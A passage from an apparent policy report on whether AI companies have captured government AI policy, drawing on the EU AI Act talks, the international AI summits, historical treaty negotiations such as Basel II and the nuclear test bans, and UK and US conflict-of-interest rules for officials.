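France might have taken the same position to help its own industry, whatever Mistral asked for. Macron wanted France to have its own AI companies well before the talks broke down. At a Paris technology fair in June 2023, when Mistral was less than two months old, he promised to "invest like crazy" in AI and shared the stage with Mensch, according to Vanham (2023). Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) reports that he was still complaining on 11 December, days after the deal, and warned that the EU could end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

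France and Germany openly told the other negotiators that companies like Mistral would suffer, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron's support for open-source exemptions as overt lobbying. *Taxonomy to Regulation* interprets the episode as ordinary EU politics, in which governments try to write their national preferences into European law so that it will be easier for them to apply later. Italy took the same side even though it had no developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha, which also suggests a wider worry about competitiveness.

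Industrial policy explains what the governments wanted, but they also had to believe that binding duties would hurt their companies badly, and they heard this largely from the companies themselves. Later testimony makes this belief look exaggerated, at least for Mistral. Mensch told the same inquiry, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), that his company employs five people to comply with regulation, and that this is tiresome but feasible. O said the rules for powerful models were no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral. These statements don't prove that Mistral's warning was wrong at the time. Both men worry more about newer start-ups, and Mistral was itself a new start-up in 2023. It is now worth €12 billion, and the final duties were lighter than those it had fought.

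In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest €15 million and run Mistral's models on its servers. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the negotiations had taken months and had overlapped with Mistral's campaign for looser rules. Mistral had asked for help as a European alternative to the American companies. If it didn't tell French ministers about the talks, it withheld information they would have wanted when judging that argument. Nobody has established whether they knew. The investment was small, and Mistral remained independent.

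It is unclear whether the French case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The government's shift towards the industry is documented, and the lobbying was deliberate and very probably had some effect, though the government already leaned that way. It is harder to show that the shift went against the public interest. Parliament's rules might have protected people better, or they might have left Europe with safer law and no AI companies, and the final Act hasn't been in force long enough to tell. The definition also requires repetition, which a single episode can't show. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because the EU still got a binding law.

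France mainly wanted Mistral to exist and grow, and could have decided to protect the company even with excellent technical advisers of its own. This isn't quite the dependence that critics of AI safety institutes have in mind.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain's agenda for the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is harder to judge because there was no earlier British position to compare it with. Rishi Sunak chose the technology investor Matt Clifford as one of his two representatives. A week after the summit, Clifford and a senior official, Emran Mian, explained their thinking to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

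Clifford said the summit had focused on catastrophic risk, such as whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement that May comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, so the agenda matched what leading companies were already saying. Some civil society groups felt left out. Mian thought the reports of a split between present and future dangers were "massively oversold", and the roundtables did cover bias. In one demonstration, government researchers showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class.

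Those researchers presented work at every roundtable, some of it not yet peer-reviewed. The government's own experts therefore had a large part in the discussion, though some had recently come from the companies. Rob Reich's recollections suggest that the concern with catastrophe also had roots in a philanthropic community outside the industry. The companies may have made an existing concern respectable for a prime minister rather than originating it.

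The main practical result was that nine developers agreed, at governments' request, to let governments test their next models for extreme national security risks before release. Clifford gave two reasons for wanting this. The first was that companies don't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. The second was that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and a company facing competition would lose ground by delaying a release that long.

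The terms were easy for the companies to accept. Clifford told the MPs that the agreement wasn't law and that in theory the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Seven of the nine had recently made voluntary safety promises to the White House, so Britain was extending commitments they had already made. Britain also didn't ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the public wouldn't have them either. That makes sense for testing what a customer could do with a chatbot, but less sense for a model that a foreign state might steal or that a company uses only internally.

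The companies alone do not explain why the commitments were voluntary. Days before the summit, Sunak had said publicly that Britain would not rush to regulate. He would probably have asked for voluntary commitments even if the companies had offered to accept a law. Clifford went back to his investment firm that Friday, telling MPs that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He joined Anthropic nearly three years later, which is very weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023.

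Company influence is easier to see in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed in December. Governments took a form of self-regulation that two of the companies had designed and asked the others, including developers in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, to adopt it.

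The policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this sort of agenda-setting. It could have benefited the public by spreading the practice of the more careful companies to others that had promised less. The drawback is that each company sets its own threshold. A government that had drafted its position from scratch might have insisted on setting the threshold itself, or might have failed to get any agreement.

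### Paris and New Delhi

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shows the need for care in interpreting a match between a government's position and a company's wishes. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity because the dangers of AI and the speed of its progress got too little attention. Britain's explanation was therefore fairly close to Anthropic's view, while the American one was close to that of companies and investors who wanted fewer rules.

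Three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The timing is weak evidence that the company influenced the refusal. Britain's concern with security went back to the Bletchley summit, and it had an obvious reason to stay close to a new American administration. The statement also imposed no duties on any company, so Anthropic had little to gain from Britain's refusal.

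By the India summit in February 2026, both countries were willing to sign another voluntary declaration. A disagreement between the US government and an American company was more revealing. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in New Delhi that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate on AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said "we totally reject global governance of AI".

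Altman may have asked for an international agency because he knew Washington would refuse. A company that requests rules nobody will make can look responsible without having to follow them. To tell whether his request was sincere, one would have to know what OpenAI's lobbyists were privately telling the administration that month.

### The institute network, the UN and China

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre had also dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. The members' joint work had been mostly technical from the start. For example, they ran the same tests in different countries and languages to see whether the results agreed. This work suits developers, because one shared testing method is cheaper for them than ten and the network cannot make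 rules. It also helps governments that want to check a developer's figures. American politics is enough to explain the name change without company influence.

The United States has consistently opposed UN efforts on AI since 2025. That September, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can assess evidence but can't regulate anyone, so it poses little threat to AI developers. The Trump administration has also opposed or left many UN bodies that have nothing to do with AI, and its general dislike of them is a simpler explanation for its position than company influence.

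In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No AI company had much to gain or lose from this agreement, and the two governments reached it for their own strategic reasons.

Nvidia got much of what it wanted on chip exports to China, a matter between two states. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had pressed for months to be allowed to sell chips powerful enough to train advanced AI there, and had spoken to President Trump. In December 2025 Trump said he had told Xi that the United States would let Nvidia sell one such chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Amodei had argued for tight controls, and the following month he compared the sales to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Trump also had his own reasons for allowing the sales, including the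 revenue and a wish for better trade relations with Beijing, and he was not persuaded by a frontier developer supplying his officials with technical knowledge.

### When the companies disagree

Nvidia succeeded and Anthropic failed, so it means little to say that a government follows "the companies". The same problem arises in Europe. Clifford told MPs that open source was one of the hardest subjects at Bletchley. Supporters of open models feared control by a few American companies, while opponents feared the release of a dangerous model that nobody could withdraw. Mistral was invited partly to argue for open models.

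Disagreement of this kind should make governments less dependent. Officials can ask one developer what is wrong with another's claim, much as telecoms companies gave American regulators arguments against the technology industry over net neutrality. This works only if the rivals have different interests in the question. In 2023 Mistral and the large American developers competed for customers, but all wanted lighter duties on models. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that Google and Microsoft lobbied less towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". A minister who heard Mistral warn about American dominance might not have realised that it wanted the same thing as the American companies on this question.

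Disagreement among AI companies also lets leaders choose the expert who agrees with them. An administration that dislikes regulation can quote the developers who call it premature, and one that wants a treaty can quote Amodei. The administration is then using company views to justify a position it already held.

The clearest test of whether dependence controls policy is a case where a company wants more regulation than its government does. The Trump administration responded coldly to both Amodei's plan for domestic law and Altman's suggestion of an international agency, although it relies on both their companies for access to their models. Britain under Andy Burnham is less informative, because the Prime Minister, UK AISI and some people in the labs all say they want international rules. If Britain gets its way at the G20, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whose idea prevailed.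 A better test would be if the companies came to oppose one of Burnham's four guardrails, such as inspection by independent experts, and British diplomats had to decide whether to keep asking for it.

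## How earlier treaties dealt with industry experts

Governments have relied before on the expertise of people they wanted to restrain, and researchers have had much longer to study those cases than the talks on AI. International rules on bank capital, shipping emissions, nuclear tests and ozone-destroying chemicals turned out very differently from one another, although in each case the people who knew the most about the subject also had the most to lose from the rules.

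### Basel II and the banks' risk models

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed that large international banks must hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while government bonds required no capital. The risk categories were so crude that a bank could take more risk without holding more capital, and in 1998 the Committee set out to replace them. It said the new accord, Basel II, should at least maintain the overall level of capital and should make competition between banks more equal.

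The largest banks had built their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2012) uses Committee documents, press reports and interviews to trace how these models got into the rules. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large American and European banks, began asking the Committee to recognise them in November 1997. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that big American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000 every member had accepted it.

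The IIF's managing director was a close friend of the Committee's chairman, and before negotiations began the IIF had set up a group to advise on the new accord. Small banks learned what was happening from the second draft, in 2001. An executive at an American association of community banks told Lall that by then the modelling approach was "already set in stone". The central banks of India and China also objected too late. Lall thinks early access matters because a decision becomes more expensive to reverse once regulators and companies have invested in it.

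The large banks stood to gain most. A 2006 impact study estimated that capital requirements would fall by up to 26.7 percent for banks using the advanced models and rise by 1.7 percent for those on the standard approach. The Committee also became more lenient towards securitisation, in which banks package loans and sell shares in them. The 1999 draft gave the safest-rated packages a risk weight of 20 percent, which the final accord lowered to 7 percent for banks using their own models. On $100 of these assets, the required capital fell from $1.60 to 56 cents. The financial crisis began before regulators had fully implemented Basel II, so the estimates of overall capital are forecasts.

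In early 1999 Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that its losses on five days in one quarter had exceeded a level that, according to its trading model, they should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If the model had been right and the days independent, that would happen less than once in 2,000 quarters. The Committee kept accepting such models despite warnings like this. It also dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A former member told Lall, "We went too far on capital relief for the trading book."

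This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than anything yet known about AI. The Committee had stated its aims in advance, the drafts show the rules moving away from them, and the IIF's papers show what it was trying to achieve. The disagreement is mostly about what caused this shift. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same talks and found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but not always influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. By Goldbach's count, international banks got 17 of their proposals into Basel II and failed with 26. But this counts minor requests and those worth billions equally, so the banks could have won what mattered most to them even though most of their proposals failed.

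Others think the United States got its way. A former regulator quoted in *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators* says the Basel process has been "essentially driven by the US interest". Lall doubts this, because Congress attacked American regulators for putting American regional banks at a disadvantage.

The Committee's meetings are secret, but someone leaked the positions of several national regulators to the trade publication Risk.net. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) used these leaks and other sources to compare the positions of regulators and banks on 30 issues in Basel II and its successor, Basel III. It found 36 objections by regulators, and in each case the largest bank in the regulator's country had also objected. In another 83 cases the bank objected, but the paper found no sign that the regulator did.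 The paper counted silence as not objecting, so it may have missed some objections.

Regulators were much more likely to side with their largest bank when a proposal threatened to put it at a disadvantage. They objected 78 percent of the time when that bank was more opposed than its foreign competitors, compared with about 10 percent when large banks everywhere were equally opposed. This looks more like defending a national company against foreign ones, much as France did for Mistral, than like obedience. Haselmann and colleagues still suspect capture, because regulators followed the largest bank just as closely in countries where small banks had a bigger share of the market. Regulators with long experience at large banks also followed those banks' views most closely, though this result comes from the tone of speeches between 2009 and 2016, not from positions in the Committee.

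Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, offers a more innocent explanation. A regulator and a bank in the same country may have similar information and separately conclude that a proposal is bad. Weakening the proposal could then correct a mistake. Even leaked positions don't show whether a regulator was captured or persuaded.

### Shipping companies on national delegations

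The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, doesn't regulate whom governments appoint to their delegations, and some appoint company employees. At the July 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee, eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives worked for the private company that runs the country's shipping registry, and Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests (Transparency International, 2018). Trade associations can also attend in their own right. At the latest meetings of the IMO's five committees, they had 312 delegates, compared with 64 from civil society groups and 101 from labour organisations.

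According to InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), business interests represented 31 percent of nations "in part" at the IMO's environment committee. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks 'Captured' by Industry* (2017) gives the underlying count as 31 of 100 states. A state with one company adviser and ten civil servants would count among the 31, although gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that businesspeople had represented these countries "rather than government officials".

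Transparency International's full report suggested that around 10 percent of IMO delegates might come from the private sector, according to Xinde Marine News, based on at least 17 countries having outsourced their registries. Seventeen is a tenth of the IMO's roughly 170 member states, so the report seems to have used the share of countries as the share of delegates. The count for the Marshall Islands is much better evidence.

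The International Maritime Organization (IMO) was slow to act on climate change. Governments gave it the job of limiting shipping emissions in 1997, and it planned to adopt only an initial strategy in April 2018. InfluenceMap blames three trade associations, which it says lobbied to delay any climate rules until 2023. The associations deny lobbying to obstruct action, according to The Maritime Executive's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017). The IMO's Secretary-General, Kitack Lim, also rejected InfluenceMap's accusations, according to Marine Link's *IMO Contests 'Corporate Capture' Report* (2017).

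The governments may have wanted delay anyway. Countries with open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners, compete for those owners' fees by offering low taxes and light rules. Five of them register more than half the world's fleet by tonnage. Many IMO conventions take effect only after states with enough tonnage have ratified them, so these countries would have great power even if they sent only civil servants. But a few delegations can't necessarily block a rule. A majority can adopt binding regulations and enforce them even against the ships of countries that voted no, as Prehn (2025) explains in a dissertation on the IMO, although members rarely vote in practice.

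The Marshall Islands is a low-lying country with a great deal to lose from rising seas, so its registry's staff had an obvious conflict of interest in climate talks. But it is hard to find out what the company delegates argued for, because the IMO's reports don't normally record who took which position, and journalists need speakers' permission to name them even in open sessions. The counts therefore show who attended, but little about how their presence affected the talks.

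### The weapons laboratories and the test bans

In the 1950s, the Americans who knew most about nuclear weapons worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), its laboratories or the Pentagon. Although they were not a private industry, they would have lost much of their work under a test ban, and secrecy made it very hard for outsiders to check their claims.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes President Eisenhower as interested in ending nuclear tests but reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, argued that the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and played down the danger of fallout. Eisenhower also heard from the physicist Isidor Rabi, who told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. In August 1956, Eisenhower told Strauss that the country could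 safely accept a ban for that reason (Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*).

In late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower gave his science advisers a formal place in the White House. They had access to secret information and could argue with the laboratories on technical grounds. Early the next year, some of them joined officials from the AEC and the Pentagon to study a test ban. In its report, published by the US State Department, the group said it could not agree whether a ban would leave the United States militarily better or worse off. Eisenhower had mostly heard that a ban would be dangerous, so this was a big change in the advice he received.

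That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The resulting moratorium lasted until September 1961.

Opponents of a ban then focused on hidden tests. New American data suggested that the Geneva scientists had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell an underground test from an earthquake. That conclusion turned out to be wrong, but it complicated the talks for years. Critics also developed elaborate theories about how the Soviet Union could cheat. With *Letter From Herter to McCone*, the Secretary of State sent the AEC's new chairman a presentation in which the science advisers warned that the talks might fail and that much of the world might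 blame the United States.

The United States long asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which implies there were about 100. The Soviet Union usually offered three. If inspectors had picked tremors at random, 20 visits would have had a 20 percent chance of finding a single hidden test and a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of five. With three visits, the chances would have been 3 and 14 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could improve these odds, but politicians had to decide what odds would deter cheating. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, was willing to accept an imperfect system, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one.

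The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Burr and Montford call it a public health success that also made underground testing routine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it in the Senate, approved it on conditions that included continued testing.

The laboratories and their allies were not solely to blame for the failure to ban underground tests. By 1963 President Kennedy would consider five or six inspections, but Nikita Khrushchev would not go above three and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), whose interviewees included Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, describes a deeper American ambivalence. Since 1945 the country had wanted both to build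 nuclear weapons and to control them, and it would have been torn between these aims even if the laboratories had not lobbied.

By 1995 the main technical question was whether old weapons would stay reliable without tests. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, examined the evidence for each type of weapon due to stay in the stockpile (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, *Nuclear Testing*, 1995). The group concluded that tests were no longer necessary to keep the weapons safe and reliable, though very small tests could add to long-term confidence. Eight days after the report's date, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. In September 1996 the United States became the first country to sign the test-ban treaty, according to Corden. Clinton was already negotiating a ban, so the report probably affected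 how strict the ban was more than whether he wanted one.

Opponents questioned the scientists as well as their findings. Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* pointed out that Sidney Drell, who chaired the study, had supported the opposite conclusion as recently as 1992. In a debate printed in the Congressional Record, a senator looked forward to both the full JASON report and one by "real nuclear weapons experts" at the laboratories. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a National Academy of Sciences panel three years later also found that the country could maintain its weapons without explosive tests. The United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. The panel included three former directors of the weapons laboratories, which supports the idea that people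 from inside an institution can judge its claims independently.

### Industry specialists and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators, spray cans and industrial cleaning. To set deadlines, governments had to know which users could give up these chemicals and how soon, and the people who made and used the equipment knew this best. The treaty's members put industry specialists on its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and the technical committees beneath it, whereas the tobacco convention is meant to keep industry away from policy.

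These specialists advise all the treaty's members together, in published reports, so a government can see what the others have been told and ask its own experts to check it. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the members first adopted terms of reference for the panel in 1989. The 2012 version includes a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosing conflicts of interest. Delegates still relied on the panel's experts to make progress on draft decisions at a meeting in July 2025, where they also discussed how to reorganise the panel, according to IISD's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

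The treaty has worked very well. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that the ozone layer is on course to recover by 2066. Many people credit the specialists with speeding up the phase-out, because the specialists could show governments that a substitute already worked. But their advice can't be why governments first restricted the chemicals, since the treaty is older than the panel.

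The other explanation is that companies could make money from the change. Chemical companies that produced CFCs could also sell the replacements, and a ban created a market for them. Many companies that only used CFCs had no reason to defend them once a substitute worked. Honest advice therefore cost the experts' employers less than it would have cost a bank or a weapons laboratory.

Some of the replacements, HFCs, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to amend the treaty to phase them down too. This doesn't show that the specialists hid anything, but experts can be right that a substitute works and still leave governments with a problem the experts weren't asked to solve.

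### What separates the cases

| Case | Experts independent of those regulated | Profitable alternative | Split among those regulated | Public record at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel II | Central bank economists | None for large banks | Small banks objected, but late | Drafts and comments, but not meetings |
| Shipping | Heavily outnumbered | Cleaner ships, at a higher cost | Some large companies wanted action | Few named positions |
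| Test bans | White House advisers, later JASON | Underground tests, later other weapons research | Scientists disagreed openly | Mostly secret in the 1950s |
| Ozone | Academics and officials | Replacement chemicals | Producers and users had different interests | Published technical reports |

Independent experts helped, but they were not enough. Economists who doubted the banks' models were right to worry, but they did not prevail. In 2010, during the talks on Basel III, the IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would reduce economic output by 3.1 percent. A study by the Committee and another official body put the loss at 0.38 percent. A month later, Lall writes, regulators decided against significantly higher requirements, although they raised the main minimum from 2 percent to 4.5 percent. Eisenhower's science advisers had more influence, partly because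 the president already wanted to stop nuclear testing and needed assurance that stopping was safe.

Having a profitable alternative seems to have mattered more. It made the ozone treaty easier, and the nuclear weapons laboratories had similar alternatives when tests were restricted. They could keep testing underground after 1963, and Clinton's plan for maintaining the stockpile offered them other research in the 1990s. Both times the president got an agreement his weapons experts could accept. Large banks had no such alternative, because holding less capital was what made them money.

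Splits within an industry are useful only if officials hear from both sides in time. Small banks had good reasons to oppose Basel II but got involved only after the main decision. In shipping, Maersk and Stena Line appeared to support climate action while the main trade associations resisted it, so governments could at least cite those companies against the claim that the industry couldn't cope.

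The effect of open records is harder to judge. The ozone panel's published reports let governments check its advice, but the test-ban talks led to a treaty despite much secrecy. Drafts of Basel II were published, but small banks read the second one too late to change it. Lall argues that early lobbying matters less when a well-informed legislature has to approve an agreement. But the need for Senate approval in 1963 gave the military more influence, so a final vote can also give experts inside government a veto.

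Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially as the ozone treaty had all of them, but they do suggest where AI talks could go wrong. UK AISI and its American counterpart somewhat resemble Eisenhower's science advisers, but they need developers' permission to see unreleased models, at least in normal times. AI companies are also divided, which should help.

A profitable alternative is harder to find for AI developers, because a company that can't train a stronger model has no obvious product to sell instead. Outside inspection costs it much less, so on this evidence Andy Burnham's guardrails should be easier to agree on than a limit on training. The White House's decision to show its testing framework only to the participating companies is closer to the early stages of Basel II. If that framework becomes the starting point for international rules, other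 governments and smaller developers may not see it until it is already hard to change.

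## Whether safeguards work

A government can ask an official with ties to an industry to sell the relevant investments, stand aside from certain decisions (recusal), or wait before lobbying former colleagues (a cooling-off period). Britain has tried all three with people who shaped its AI policy.

### Selling the investments

Ian Hogarth was a technology investor when he became chair of the taskforce that grew into UK AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four investments that fell directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three, along with a stake in Faculty, an AI company outside that scope. He still held shares in Stability AI but arranged to gain nothing from them.

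The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, when he took the post. If a hypothetical holding was worth £1 million then and £3 million when he sold it, he would get £1 million, so nothing he decided or learned as chair could make those shares worth more to him. This is stricter than an ordinary sale because shares in private companies can take months to sell, and the owner would normally profit from any rise in the meantime.

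Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed not to take part in Plural's decisions on companies within the institute's scope or in the institute's purchases from companies he had invested in, and not to pass on confidential information. Outsiders can't easily check promises like these. An investor in technology startups also gains when the whole sector does well, and can't sell that interest without changing careers.

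Requiring officials to sell their shares could make it harder for governments to recruit. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion in mid-2023 and at $965 billion by June 2026, and most of that rise came after Hogarth had sold. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for UK AISI today and has to sell might give up future gains worth many times the institute's salary. It seems reasonable to require a chair or chief negotiator to sell, but to let a junior engineer keep the shares and recuse themselves.

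Nobody knows whether Hogarth's sale improved any decision. UK AISI published unflattering findings about developers while he was chair, but it might have done so without the sale.

### Waiting before lobbying

Rishi Sunak and his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both joined Anthropic in 2025, Sunak as a part-time adviser and Booth-Smith in external affairs. Under the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' separate letters on Sunak (*Advice Letter*, 2025) and Booth-Smith (*Advice Letter*, 2025), neither man could lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his official contacts to influence policy, or advise the company on government contracts for two years after leaving office. Booth-Smith couldn't deal with the government on Anthropic's behalf unless the government approached him first. Sunak couldn't initiate contact, and could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics.

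Both men left government in July 2024. Their two-year limits started then, not when they joined Anthropic, so the limits ended in early July 2026, after covering about a year of Booth-Smith's new job and nine months of Sunak's. Two months later, Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Nothing public suggests that either man has lobbied the government about it. Parliament's own bans on paid lobbying still apply to Sunak while he sits in the Commons and to Booth-Smith while he sits in the Lords. The ban on using confidential government information has no end date.

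The committee thought the risks were limited, partly because a new government had changed policy and the men's knowledge was at least eleven months old. Booth-Smith said his only contact with Anthropic while in office was at a May 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies, which he observed without speaking. The change of government may have done more than the ban to reduce the men's influence. The study of American lobbyists found that a lobbyist's connection to a politician loses much of its value once that politician leaves office.

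A lobbying ban stops a former prime minister from phoning ministers on a company's behalf, but the company can send someone else with the same request. Anthropic told the committee that other senior staff would do its lobbying. The government loses little expertise through the ban, since the people it covers have already left. A much longer ban, however, might put off recruits who expect to return to industry.

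The conditions did even less to limit influence on other governments. Booth-Smith could not lobby contacts he had made in foreign governments "for the purpose of securing business", but he could still have asked a European minister he had met at Downing Street to oppose a clause in an AI agreement. Sunak's conditions mention only the British government. His restriction to internal advice probably kept him from lobbying foreign leaders too, but only until July 2026.

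### Standing aside from decisions

Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when he accepted a job at Anthropic. ARIA spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. Clifford was to be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA also held a commercial licence with Anthropic, so its chair would be working for one of its suppliers.

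Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford planned to take a new job, and decided that he could do it while staying at ARIA. The science minister told MPs that Clifford had agreed to stand aside from ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic, with further safeguards for confidential information (McDonald, 2026). The new job became public on 2 September, and Clifford decided to resign from ARIA four days later, after senior MPs had objected strongly. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper.

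In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too large for recusal. McDonald's reply did not answer this, but it set out stricter terms for the two months in which Clifford stayed on while the government looked for a successor. ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to avoid decisions on the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.

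Those terms show why recusal works poorly for someone who leads an organisation. A narrow recusal lets the chair influence decisions that affect his employer along with everyone else, while a broad one would keep him out of much of ARIA's work. McDonald has asked officials to consider stronger procedures. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review its rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies. No published reply to Byrne is known.

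The terms covered only what Clifford did at ARIA. They did not limit what he could say to foreign governments for Anthropic, although talking to them was his new job. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

Paul Christiano's recusal in the United States has lasted longer. Financial News reported that he has remained a Commerce Department adviser since joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but recuses himself from government work related to OpenAI, including tests of its models. By contrast, when he joined the American testing centre in 2024, he gave up his role in the trust that oversees Anthropic.

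Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15 percent over the next three years and called for international coordination. These statements suggest that the company has not persuaded him to worry less, but he still has a conflict of interest because a director has duties to the organisation whatever he believes about its safety.

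His recusal works well for a test of an OpenAI model, since a colleague can take over. It works less well for a test of an Anthropic model, where a bad result could send customers to OpenAI, and worst for general advice, such as whether the United States should accept outside inspection of all frontier developers. A broader recusal would also be a big loss to the government, because few other people know as much about testing these models.

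### Whose decisions the rules protect

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own financial interests or those of an organisation they serve as a director. A particular matter can be a contract, a test, or a rule aimed at a small, identifiable group, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. If Christiano counts as a federal employee and has no waiver, he may have to avoid more than work on OpenAI's own models. Whether a national position on AI is a particular matter would depend on how narrowly it targets the few frontier developers.

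Officials who come from industry face a weaker rule. For a year, they should normally stay out of cases in which their former employer is a party, but they can still work on general policy that affects that employer. Joe Biden's appointees pledged to wait two years and to stay out of work on some regulations too, but President Trump revoked that pledge in January 2025.

Britain closed its Advisory Committee on Business Appointments on 13 October 2025, four days after the update to Sunak's letter. The Prime Minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now vets former ministers' new jobs, and the Civil Service Commission vets those of senior officials and special advisers. The committee could do little more than publicise a breach, but the government said it would now ask ministers who seriously break the rules to repay their severance money. The two-year lobbying ban stayed much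 the same.

EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if the work relates to what they did in their last three years in office and could harm its interests.

| System | Usual limits after leaving | Lobbying a foreign government for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Two years without lobbying the British government, for ministers and the most senior officials | No general ban |
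| United States | A permanent ban on representing others in specific cases the official handled; one or two years without lobbying former colleagues, for senior officials | No general ban |
| EU institutions | Approval of jobs for two years; normally 12 months without lobbying former colleagues, for senior officials | No general ban, but the institution can restrict a particular job |

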